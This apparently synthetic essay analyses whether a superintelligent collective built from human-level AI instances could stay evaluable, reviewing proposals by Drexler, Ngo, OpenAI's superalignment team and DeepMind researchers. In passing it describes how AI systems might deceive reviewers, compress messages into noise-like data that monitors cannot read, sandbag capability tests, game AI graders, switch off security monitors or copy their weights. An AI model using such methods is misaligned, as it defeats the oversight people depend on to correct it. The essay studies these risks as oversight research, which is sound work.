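# Whether a collective superintelligence built from human-level AI instances can be evaluated

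## The argument and its six premises

A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing person or organisation across many fields. One proposal for reaching superhuman ability safely is to build such a system from AI instances that are each no more capable than a skilled person. People can usually tell whether a skilled colleague has done a job well. Proponents reason that if people can do the same for each member of the collective, they can still judge the collective's work after it surpasses them.

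A laboratory might run 30,000 instances at once, each about as able as a good engineer. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about that many agents working at any one time on its busiest internal platform in August 2026. One instance might be hunting for a memory leak while another designs an experiment and a few hundred write tests. A manager could pick any single piece of this work and judge its quality in an afternoon. The laboratory as a whole might do more engineering than any firm, yet its staff could still understand each piece.

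However, a manager who can check any piece may not have checked them all, and even a manager who has checked them all still has to check the combined result. Much of the dispute over the proposal concerns these two gaps.

An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context (the text and records it is working from), tools and task. Instances of the same model share the same training but work separately. Adding more of them mostly requires more hardware. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly from Google DeepMind, that operators can copy a digital system's memory along with its code, and can start, halt and resume copies as needed. A human-level cap is a rule or design choice that keeps every instance no more capable than a skilled person.

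A system is evaluable when people, with help they can trust, can tell its good work from its bad work and its safe conduct from its unsafe conduct. Reviewers of AI work will use software tests and very probably other AI instances, much as engineers use load calculations and test rigs to approve a bridge. An evaluable system could still be unsafe, but people could find that out and switch it off. The proposal relies on component-wise review to evaluate the system, with reviewers judging each part's work separately.

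### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished collective, speed and quality superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Collective superintelligence* follows Bostrom in defining the collective form as a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance "vastly outstrips" that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*).

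Companies, governments and academic fields are already collective intelligences of a sort, but a collective superintelligence must, by definition, outperform them by a wide margin and in many fields at once. Genewein and colleagues roughly quantify that margin. They use "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) to mean at least a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that does so perhaps ten times faster. Programs that are superhuman in one domain, such as the Go player AlphaGo, do not qualify. They allow that one ASI may consist of millions of instances, and they set the bar high partly to avoid having to settle where an individual ends and a collective begins.

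Evaluators need to settle that boundary. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, lists three ways a collective superintelligence differs from a comparable speed superintelligence. The collective needs tasks that can be split into parallel parts, it has more communication overhead, and none of its members is as fast. For example, a person working at ten times normal speed will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. The guide tentatively concludes that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective could, at least as well. It considers diversity as an exception, since groups bring together people with different knowledge, but doubts it because a single fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

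If that is right, nobody should choose the collective form for its ability. Its appeal is that it consists of parts small enough for people to handle, which quality superintelligence does not. The guide explains quality superintelligence by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals, or between people with and without some cognitive faculty. A reviewer on the lower side of such a gap is poorly equipped to evaluate a system on the higher side.

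The three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but according to the guide, Bostrom thinks they share "indirect reach" because each could eventually lead to the others. A collective that stayed perfectly evaluable could therefore still design a quality superintelligence, so the proposal would achieve little by limiting what the collective consists of without some control over what it builds.

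Collectives also vary in how closely their members are integrated. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, Nick Bostrom asks whether the internet could become more than the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" and come to house one unified super-intellect. The proposal depends on the collective being loosely integrated. When thousands of instances continuously share memory and learning, it is hard to say what a reviewer would be examining if she examined one part.

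### The six premises

The case for the proposal rests on six claims:

1. Developers can hold each instance at human level, and can tell that they have done so.
2. Many such instances together can do what no human organisation can.
3. People can judge the work of a human-level instance.
4. If every part passes, the whole passes.
5. People can review enough of the work.
6. Developers and states will accept the cap.

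From these it follows that the world can have a superintelligence that stays evaluable.

The cap and the claim about numbers together give a superintelligence with human-level parts. The claims about judging, composition and review capacity make it evaluable. Composition is the step from "every part has the property" to "the whole has the property". Without the sixth claim, that people would accept the cap, the argument would still describe a system that somebody could build, but would give no reason to expect anyone to build it or to keep it that way. A reader might therefore accept the first five claims and still think the proposal useless in practice, or might think the cap politically easy but the composition step hopeless.

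The composition claim starts from "every part passes", but the claim about review capacity is only that people will review "enough". Reviewers therefore have to infer the state of the work they did not read from the work they did. Suppose that the laboratory's 30,000 instances each hand in one piece of work, and that reviewers draw 300 pieces at random, examine them flawlessly and find no faults. By ordinary sampling statistics, they can then be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of all the pieces are faulty, which still allows for up to about 300 faulty pieces. Whether 300 is tolerable depends on whether one bad part can ruin the whole, and on whether the faults are scattered at random or concentrated in the one place where they do damage. Instances of a single model may well make the same mistake together, which would matter far more if the mistake were a security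 hole than if it were a spelling error.

The premises are also in tension with one another. Adding instances makes the collective more likely to surpass human organisations, but it also produces more work for someone to review. The claim about numbers conflicts more deeply with the composition claim. If 30,000 instances can do together what none of them can do alone, some of that ability must come from how they divide the work, pass it on and fit it together. Component-wise review covers the parts but not this arrangement, where much of what is new about the system would be found. A defender of the proposal could reply that the arrangement is itself a design that people can inspect, much as they inspect an organisation chart or a production line. That reply is fairly strong for a fixed pipeline but weak for instances that arrange themselves as they go.

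### Why a single far-superhuman system looks harder to evaluate

The proposal is interesting because there are several reasons to expect people to have more trouble with the usual alternative, a single system far above human level.

If a system can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot, some of its work will contain steps that reviewers cannot follow, or steps that they can follow individually without seeing why the whole plan should succeed. They could wait to see whether the plan works, which is a sensible way to judge a recipe but a poor way to judge a financial system or a virus-resistant crop, where failure may come late, or only once, and may be hard to undo.

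Second opinions are also scarcer above human level. A manager who distrusts an engineer's report can hire another engineer, but a superhuman system's only peers are other AI systems, and a reviewer who doubts one of them will usually have similar grounds for doubting the next. A system that understands its reviewers much better than they understand it could also deceive them by producing work that suits their blind spots, and they would have no obvious way to distinguish that from good work. A human-level instance might try the same thing, but it would be about as good at it as a human fraudster, and auditors have some experience with human fraud.

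Some superhuman work can still be evaluated, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Among recent AI achievements, Genewein and colleagues list a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify a proof line by line. A reader can trust such a proof without understanding how the system found it, provided that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. But there is no equivalent of Lean for most of the work people would want from a superintelligence, such as strategy, policy or the design of institutions.

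A single system also has the advantage that evaluators know what to test. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Distributional AGI Safety* that the developers of a single AI agent with general intelligence could in principle confirm its capability level, characterise its alignment and add safeguards. It is less clear where they would apply those tests if general intelligence first appeared across a network of less capable agents, a scenario Tomašev and colleagues call "patchwork AGI".

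A serious objection is that a group of AIs collectively far smarter than any group of people is as hard to oversee as one very smart AI, so the proposal only moves the problem from the individual AI to the group. This is probably correct for a collective whose members talk freely among themselves for the equivalent of decades. But the operators of a collective have options that the operators of a single mind lack. They can keep instances apart and still get useful work out of them, align each one before it meets the others, set the terms on which they meet, and keep people at the points where work passes from one instance to another. It is unclear how much these options help, and how much ability the collective loses when its operators use them.

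### Outputs, processes and the conduct of the system

"Evaluate" can refer to three different activities, and people who disagree about the proposal are sometimes thinking of different ones.

Suppose the laboratory's client is a bank that wants faster payment software. Reviewers can evaluate the output, in this case the new code, by checking whether it runs, whether it is faster and whether it loses anyone's money. They can also evaluate the process that produced it by reading the instance's commands, messages and intermediate reasoning. Two instances might submit identical code, one after honest work and the other after switching off a security monitor or copying a competitor's private files. Only a review of the process would catch the difference, but it requires far more reading and depends on the records being complete and faithful.

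Evaluating each instance separately can miss problems in the system as a whole. Over several months, the 30,000 instances decide among themselves which jobs come first, which teams get computing time, and which of them hold which passwords. Each decision may be reasonable and each record clean, yet the bank could end up with software that nobody can maintain without the collective, even if no instance planned it. Noticing this requires collective-level evaluation, which means watching the group as one system. Tomašev and colleagues argue more generally that interactions between agents may lead to harmful collective behaviour that the established properties of the individual agents do not necessarily predict. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on institutions for economies of AI agents, describes a gap between verifying the safety of each agent and assuring the safety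 of the system.

Component-wise review examines the outputs and processes of single instances. It supports conclusions about the system's conduct only if the composition claim holds, so anyone who rejects that claim has to evaluate the collective directly or leave it unevaluated.

### The main worry about each premise

AI models have uneven abilities, so an instance that is ordinary at one task may far exceed any person at another, and there may be no single "human level" at which to hold it. Many competent instances may never overtake the best human organisations if coordination takes too much effort or too many tasks cannot be divided. Reviewers may miss faults even in work of their own standard, particularly when the worker is skilled at making things look right. Parts that are each correct and harmless may combine into an incorrect and harmful result. Instances may produce work so much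 faster than trusted people can read it that reviewers check only a token sample. Any developer or state that drops the cap may gain an advantage over those that keep it, which gives each of them a reason to drop it first.

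## Proposals to build superintelligence from human-level parts

Four proposals come close to the argument, but none includes all six premises. Only OpenAI's 2023 superalignment plan aimed to keep the parts near human level, and only for one stage. The other three discuss how a group could become more able than its members, and whether such a group would be easier to control than a single powerful mind.

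### Bounded tasks instead of bounded ability

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) started from the way companies already develop AI, whereas earlier writers had pictured a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Researchers produce algorithms and training methods, and developers turn these into products that each perform a service, such as translating a document or steering a car. As AI takes over more of the research and development, new services arrive faster. Drexler called the end point Comprehensive AI Services. It is a pool of systems, including systems that develop new systems, that together could do anything a general intelligence could do.

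His example is engineering design. A client tells a conversational system what she wants built, and a second system turns her wishes into a technical specification. Other systems then generate candidate designs, simulate them, score them and store the useful ones for later projects. Human engineers divide the work in much the same way. A single general agent would have to go through these steps too, but nobody outside it could see them or test them separately.

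Drexler limits each system's task rather than capping its ability at human level, and he expects some of the services to be superhuman. A translation system, for example, would translate better if it knew more psychology, history and chemistry than any person, but its task would still end with the translation. He thinks strong optimisation helps keep systems to their tasks, because optimising a system hard for one bounded task removes any computation it spends on something else.

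The people who judge the work then have a harder job than they would under the six-premise argument. Drexler's answer is to use more AI. Rival systems would criticise one another's proposals, and models trained on human opinions would flag features that people are likely to dislike. He also thinks that systems built to check one another would rarely collude. But the critics would probably have to be superhuman too, so people would again be short of second opinions they can trust. Drexler concedes that competition may favour systems that give appealing advice over those that give good advice.

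He says that some arrangements of stable components could behave in unexpected and troublesome ways, and that coupled services might start to act like an agent that nobody designed. He expects researchers to learn which arrangements to avoid, and he wants developers to test the whole system as well as its components. He considers this easier than confining an agent that can rewrite itself, but lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

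Drexler argues that basic research and applications need different amounts of human review. In basic research, people can set objectives and watch for danger from outside the loop without slowing it down, since a better training algorithm doesn't affect the world until somebody uses it. Applications require human judgement because they are meant to give people what they want. The claim about basic research depends on research systems staying inside the research environment, but a system that can write and run code can affect the world before anyone releases it.

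### A population of general agents

In *AGIs as collectives*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) imagines many AGIs (artificial general intelligences, each able to do the range of things a person can) working together much as people do. Unlike Drexler's specialist services, these AGIs may start out as identical copies, can each take on any role, and might have large-scale goals of their own. Ngo expects such populations because a developer who has trained one AGI will have strong reasons to copy it and let the copies share what they learn. He compares this with how chimpanzees might see human history, in which no single human was clever enough to take over the world, but millions of humans became so by building on one another's culture.

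He then compared a collective with a single AGI that could do the same amount of high-level work, such as scientific research. The members of a collective need a common language, which people might be able to read, while the modules of a single AGI may develop private ways of signalling to each other. But AIs could communicate faster than people talk, so Ngo suggested restricting how much data they can exchange. Donald Hobson pointed out in a comment under Ngo's post that AIs under a tight limit would compress their messages, and well-compressed data looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decompress it. Operators could insist on plain English, but they would then have to check that it meant what it appeared to mean.

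A collective is also easier to reorganise. How well a group solves problems depends partly on its rules for sharing information and settling disputes, and the group can rewrite those rules. Training fits the modules of a single AGI together more tightly, which makes them more efficient but harder to rearrange. Ngo remarks that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating. Because a collective is flexible, operators can correct a bad structure, but its members can also change one that reviewers have already approved.

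A collective is harder to retrain than a single AGI. Developers can train a single AGI on a new objective much as they trained it on the old one. When a group succeeds or fails together, it is hard to work out which members were responsible. An agent that starts learning a useful skill may get in the others' way at first, lower the group's reward and so learn to stop trying. A laboratory might therefore notice that its collective was behaving badly without knowing which members to change.

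Members with different goals may work against one another, which would make the collective less single-minded than one AGI of the same ability. Competition between them might have the opposite effect. Ngo again uses the example of chimpanzees, which are less safe because human companies compete, even though few companies have any interest in harming them.

Ngo concludes that the danger depends mainly on how developers train the members, and that if they use the same training regime for both designs, it is "much less clear" which design people should prefer. When Wei Dai asked in the comments what he meant by "safer", Ngo answered that an AGI becomes safer as it loses the properties that the main arguments for danger depend on, such as agency, unbounded goals and a lack of interpretability. Dai replied that most types of AGI are probably unsafe, so being less agentic would not make one safe.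 Both may be right, since a collective could be easier to understand than a single AGI and still too hard for people to evaluate.

### Human level as a deliberate choice

In 2023, OpenAI gave a new team four years to work out how to align superintelligence, or make it reliably pursue what people intend. The company committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, explained the plan that July in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The team would train an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, make sure it was trustworthy enough for the job, and run it at very large scale. These automated researchers would then work out how to align a more capable version of themselves, which would continue the work.

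One of Leike's reasons for aiming at roughly human level was that his team might be able to supervise a system at that level. The methods developers used on chatbots depended on people understanding in detail what the system was doing, and he did not expect them to work on a superintelligence. He thought extensions of them might work on a system that did difficult research without doing it "crazily differently than humans would".

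Leike was also trying to get useful skills without too many dangerous ones. He worried about a model that could lie coherently or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) outside the company's control, but not about one that knew more facts than any researcher. He told Filan that developers could measure the dangerous abilities and compare them with how much the model helped with research. On this view, "human level" describes a profile of skills more than a single point on a scale.

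Leike liked the idea of recruiting AI because it scales much faster than hiring people, and he spoke of thousands of years' worth of work every week. That would require automating 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks, because the tasks left to people limit total output. If all tasks take equally long and one in a hundred still needs a person, output can grow about a hundredfold at most.

Finally, the automated researcher would only have to be useful to OpenAI, whereas a safer but noticeably less capable chatbot would struggle in the market. The team could therefore divide the work into small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and accept some loss of ability in return for more control.

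Filan objected that a good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards goals and understand very well how AI systems go wrong, which sounds like a dangerous system. Leike thought that only experiments could show which skills would develop first, and that small tasks did not require long-term goals. Filan replied that even choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike would put that wider aim in the instructions and have people judge each suggestion, without training the system to pursue results years ahead. This answers the worry about long-term goals fairly well but does much less to support the composition premise, because a series of suggestions that each look sensible may still take a research programme in the wrong direction. Leike also worried that a smart system could present its results so that people who acted on them would give it more power.

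He was hopeful about human judgement because he thought evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it, as a reader can often recognise a good paper she could not have written. But he accepted that nobody could look at everything millions of virtual researchers produced. AI assistants would have to help, for example by pointing out a bug that a person could then confirm. This resembles iterated amplification, in which people supervise stronger assistants with help from the ones they have already trained.

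Leike also proposed a way to test the assistants. Researchers plant a flaw in an answer and train a model to tell the flawed version from the sound one. They then ask the model to criticise the flawed answer and count how often it mentions the flaw. If it can detect many more flaws than it reports, reviewers cannot rely on its criticism. Filan asked whether the process might drift towards criticisms that merely sound good to people, and Leike agreed that this was one of the main questions his team had to answer.

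Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, before the four years were up, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. The plan ended because of events inside the company, so its end is little evidence of whether the method would have worked.

### General intelligence that nobody planned

*Distributional AGI Safety*, published in December 2025 by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest recent account of how patchwork AGI, in which general intelligence is spread across a network, might arise. The hypothesis starts from the fact that AI abilities are uneven. The same model may reason like a doctoral student on one problem and make a basic mistake on an easier one. Agents also differ in their tools and in the software that steers them, so one may be able to do tasks that another cannot.

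They illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends, and agent A combines the results into a summary. The four can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. However, one agent with a search tool and the ability to run code could now do much the same, so the example shows that agents can combine their skills but not that the result would be superhuman.

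The reasons for expecting such networks are mainly economic. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a market of many specialised agents, with other systems passing each task to a suitable one. Shared standards make this easier. For example, the Model Context Protocol connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent lets agents communicate. The network will grow slowly if connecting agents to one another and to a company's work stays expensive, but it could grow faster than the safeguards around it if connecting them becomes almost free.

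General intelligence might then arrive gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduces a much better system for distributing tasks. It might also arrive without a central coordinator, because agents can find one another and buy the skills they lack. Tomašev and colleagues warn that nobody may recognise it at first. The network might include people whom the agents hire for narrow jobs, with the agents setting the objectives.

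An agent in the patchwork falls short of general intelligence, but it may be far better than any person at its own speciality, so the proposal does not limit agents to human-level ability. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to be aligned individually, and they add market rules and monitoring of the whole network because harm may come from the interactions between agents. They would also have people verify an agent's output before it affects the outside world, but they think this may be insufficient, since a capable system could manipulate its reviewers or send them more than they can check.

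Tomašev and colleagues do think a multi-agent system may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. Overseers cannot easily regulate what happens inside a neural network, but they can record a transaction between two agents, charge for it, slow it down or block it. This advantage depends on somebody having built a market where agents have to trade in the open. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about spontaneous emergence, which could happen in a network without such a market. They also expect digital agents to exchange data at very high rates, and overseers would learn little from even a complete record of messages they could not read. Their claim is therefore plausible for a designed and controlled market, but much weaker for agents that meet on the open internet.

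### Where the proposals stand on the six premises

| Premise | Drexler | Ngo | Superalignment plan | Tomašev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can hold each instance at human level | Rejects the cap as unnecessary; limits tasks instead | Leaves open | Asserts it roughly, for the first stage | Leave open; a specialist may be superhuman |
| Many instances can do what no human organisation can | Asserts superhuman ability, but from varied and partly superhuman services | Asserts that the group exceeds its members; human organisations left open | Asserts it for the amount of research | Treat it as a serious possibility |
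| People can judge a human-level instance's work | Asserts more: people can judge superhuman services, with AI help | Leaves open | Asserts it for alignment research, with AI help | Leave open |
| If every part passes, the whole passes | Denies it as a general rule | Gives reasons for doubt | Relies on it without defending it | Deny it |
| People can review enough of the work | Asserts it, with people mostly outside the research loop | Leaves open | Denies it for people without AI help | Doubt it at high volume |
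| Developers and states will accept the cap | Has no cap; sees little practical reason to build riskier agents | Leaves open | Leaves open; relies on one company's choice | Leave open; warn that safer agents may cost more |

The proposals also differ in whether they depend on anyone choosing them. Drexler and Tomašev et al. describe ability that may arise from ordinary commercial development, regardless of what safety researchers prefer. Drexler also recommends the pattern, partly because developers are more likely to adopt safety measures that fit what they are already doing. If these forecasts are right, a defender of the human-level proposal would not need to persuade anybody to build systems out of many agents, but would still have to persuade developers to keep each agent at human level, because a business that pays for a better specialist gains nothing by stopping there. OpenAI chose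 that level deliberately, but for a research tool that never had to compete, and it planned to move beyond human level once the tool had done its work.

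## What counts as one instance at human level

Premise 1 is that developers can hold each instance at human level and tell that they have. The phrase "human level" works well enough for people because human abilities go together in fairly predictable ways. An engineer who can redesign a bank's database can usually also work out what the bank wants, reads about as fast as her colleagues, and needs to sleep. An AI model might redesign the database in an hour, misunderstand the request and start the next job at once. To judge whether it is at human level, evaluators have to separately assess its depth of skill, its breadth of knowledge, its speed, its memory and how long it can work on one task before it goes wrong.

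### An uneven profile

Current models are far above human level in breadth, speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues note that language models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. A human-level cap on these abilities would ban every frontier model.

Depth of skill varies much more, and mathematics is among the strongest areas. Genewein and colleagues list FrontierMath, a set of advanced problems, as a benchmark that models are rapidly saturating, and Epoch AI, which maintains it, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026. Two months later the AI newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Models are also strong in cybersecurity. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level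 of cyber capability, one above High. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI work in which AI found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could give users more control over a machine than they should have.

Models do much worse when a task calls for judgement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its researcher Noam Brown said that the model surpassed top human intelligence in some domains. He may be right, and so may thezvi, who wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart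 But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted.

The skills in which chatbots are below human level also change over time. In a 2023 interview with Filan, Leike gave arithmetic as his example, at least compared with a person using pen and paper. Anyone drafting a cap that year might have left out mathematics as nothing to worry about.

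### Working time

METR uses a "time horizon" to measure how long a task a model can manage. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50 per cent horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In a blog post of the same title about the work (2025), METR explained that agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. The length of task an instance can manage is therefore a separate dimension from its skill at individual steps.

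METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If this is the usual 50 per cent measure, the model fails about half of such tasks, and an employee who failed that often would not keep her job. The model may also need only a few hours for the tasks it finishes. The week-long figure could therefore describe a worker that is less reliable than a competent employee but much faster.

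Time horizons also measure ability unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated them from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A cap on time horizon set in hours would be strict in one part of the scale and loose in another.

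The gap between tests and real work may be larger still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR's chart with data that Google and OpenAI released about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, models managed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. On METR's chart, the 80 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was 4 hours. Naam attributes the gap to tests favouring neat tasks with answers a computer can check, whereas real work is messy. His adjustment is a judgement call, but even doubling his figures would leave most of the gap.

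Whether a model with a one-week horizon is at human level depends partly on which humans the testers timed. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. A task that takes one of those programmers a 40-hour week could take the expert half a day.

### Which skills, and which human

A rule that no instance may be "more capable than a skilled person" is unclear unless it specifies which skills it covers. It bans every instance if it covers all skills, but if it covers only average ability, it permits an instance that writes badly and hacks computers better than any person. Leike's suggestion of measuring the dangerous skills is a sensible compromise.

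But somebody has to write the list of dangerous skills in advance. In December 2026, just after American agencies and technology companies issued statements on advances in cryptography, thezvi warned in *AI #197* that AI would gain abilities nobody had considered, and that a fixed list of what AI will do is a bad premise to reason from. A cap would therefore need regular revision, and would be out of date for some time before each update.

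The drafters would also have to choose a human to compare with, and three choices seem natural.

One possible standard is the median person. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, though they expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks. They treat the median as a minimum. It would be nearly useless as a maximum, because the median person cannot write software, read a balance sheet or diagnose an illness, and a collective of instances limited to that level could not do engineering.

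Human level could also mean the level of the best expert in each field. A cap set there would allow almost all the work that people want done. But no person is the best chemist, lawyer, programmer and negotiator at once, and a system that matched the best in every field would have very few human peers to check it in any one field and none across all of them. Genewein and colleagues think that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. Experts also get better as their tools improve, and an expert with a 2026 AI assistant can do things that no expert could do in 2010. An expert cap would therefore have to name a year and a set of tools, or it would rise over time.

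The remaining choice is to set the limit by the reviewer, so that no instance may be more capable than the person who judges its work, at least in the skills it would need to mislead her. This fits the purpose of the cap best, because the argument needs instances to be at human level only so that people can evaluate each instance. But developers would find the rule awkward to apply, because the limit changes with every reviewer. The same model could comply when a senior security engineer reads its code and break the rule when her trainee takes over. If the reviewer may use AI tools, the limit rises with the tools' abilities and depends on how far she can trust them.

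A workable cap would probably combine these standards, allowing expert-level ability in ordinary work but much less in deception, hacking and self-copying. Such a cap would be complicated but possible to write down. However, some skills fit both categories. A good security engineer has to know how to break into systems, so a low limit on hacking would also rule out some of the most useful instances.

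### Where one instance ends

A cap on each instance also requires people to agree on what one instance is. The working definition is one running copy of a model, which is clear for a chatbot answering a question but less clear for the agents laboratories now run.

In a comment on Ngo's *AGIs as collectives*, Donald Hobson doubted that there is a real dividing line between one AI and many. He accepted that some cases are clearly one AI and others clearly a population, but thought that many fall in between. He compared the problem to defining a planet, where astronomers faced with ambiguous icy lumps have to decide whether to go by roundness or a cleared orbit. He suggested two ways to sharpen the distinction. The first counts AIs as separate if they have different final goals, so that one might act unpredictably to stop another from anticipating it. The second counts them as separate if someone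 could cut every cable between two sets of computers and both sides would go on pursuing goals.

Suppose one of the laboratory's agents receives a job and starts forty sub-agents to do parts of it. By the working definition, there are forty-one instances. Hobson's two tests give different answers, because the sub-agents all serve the same goal but most would carry on with their parts if they lost their connection to the others. The count matters to the developer. If she tested the agent with permission to start sub-agents, she measured a small collective and may have credited one instance with the collective's score. If she tested it alone, she may have approved an agent that can do forty people's work on request.

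An agent that keeps memory files for six months can be counted in two ways. Each time it restarts, a new running copy reads the notes that earlier copies left. Counting running copies gives a long series of short-lived instances, while counting by memory gives one worker who has been at the bank for half a year and may know its systems better than anyone on the staff. Hobson listed nine degrees of sameness between two AIs at particular moments, from exact copies, through successive states of one agent and copies that share an earlier memory, to systems with different architectures. Operators can copy an agent at any moment, so its history branches like a family tree, and people have to choose where on the tree to start counting a new instance.

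A faster instance can do more work but still counts as one instance. An instance that works without rest at fifty times human speed does the equivalent of 8,400 human working hours in a week, more than four years of work for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. Each page of that work might be of ordinary human quality, so a definition of "human level" that limits only quality would include this instance. In Bostrom's terms, though, it would be close to a speed superintelligence, and a collective of such instances would draw its power from speed as well as numbers.

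Hobson's own example comes from iterated amplification, in which developers can train a single network to imitate the answers that a group of people or AIs reaches together. The result is architecturally one AI, but if the imitation lost nothing, it would be equivalent to an exponentially large number of people consulting one another. The network has no separate members to disconnect and no messages between them to read. A laboratory could therefore build a perfectly evaluable collective, train one model on its output and end up with the single superhuman system that the collective was supposed to avoid.

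Hobson's objection doesn't defeat the premise, because people can set a boundary by convention where no natural one exists, as astronomers did when they defined "planet". The most useful convention here would count everything between two points where a person can read and stop the traffic as one instance, and apply the cap to all of it together. An agent with forty sub-agents would count as one instance if nobody could read their messages, and it would then almost certainly exceed the cap. The imitating network would also count as one instance, and it would fail on ability. The drawback is that developers would have to build the inspection points before they could say how many instances they had.

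### Why compliance is hard to measure

Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot, since a failure may come from a badly worded task or a missing tool. Developers normally accept this because they mostly want to know what their models can do. A cap, however, requires them to establish an upper limit on a model's abilities.

A model might also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In his review of GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi lists sandbagging among the things users have to worry about, and says the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. A developer normally hopes for a high score, so she will investigate a surprisingly low one. Under a cap, she hopes for a low score and has less reason to investigate when she gets it.

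Tests lag behind models as well. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Outsiders are further behind than the laboratories. In an eleven-week examination of Anthropic's research, METR found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff were already using the strongest of them in their work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR cautioned that the capability index it used for those models measures tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

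An instance can also become more capable after its test. Genewein and colleagues describe how extra computing time, document retrieval, tools and surrounding software raise a model's performance, although they think extra computing time soon stops helping today's models. If a laboratory tested an instance in March and gave it a better search tool and a large code library in June, the March result would no longer apply, even though the weights were the same. A cap would have to cover the whole configuration, and someone would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed.

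Finally, the scores have no natural unit. The forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another, so a small step in score might be a huge step in ability. A ranking is enough to place an instance above or below a group of people who took the same test, and a defender of the cap can reply that testers need nothing more. But a ranking does not show how much harm slightly exceeding the cap would do.

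### The abstraction barrier

Besides any limits people impose, a natural limit might help keep instances at human level. Genewein and colleagues describe a hypothesis of their co-author Alexander Lerchner, called the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mostly from things people have written, which already contain the concepts people use. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts without an agent that experiences the world and connects it to symbols. If he is right, a model might recombine human ideas with superhuman speed and memory but never go beyond them.

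Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models get, but with no science from Newton onward. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. If they are right, models may be saturating benchmarks because they are mastering what people already know, and their progress could slow after that. A single instance might then stay near human level while groups of instances went further, as the proposal requires.

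The thought experiment shows little about whether one AI is more limited than one human, because no single person of the year 1600 could have reached general relativity either. It took many people, with instruments and experiments, about three centuries. The recent mathematics doesn't settle the question, because a very long proof can be new without containing a new basic concept.

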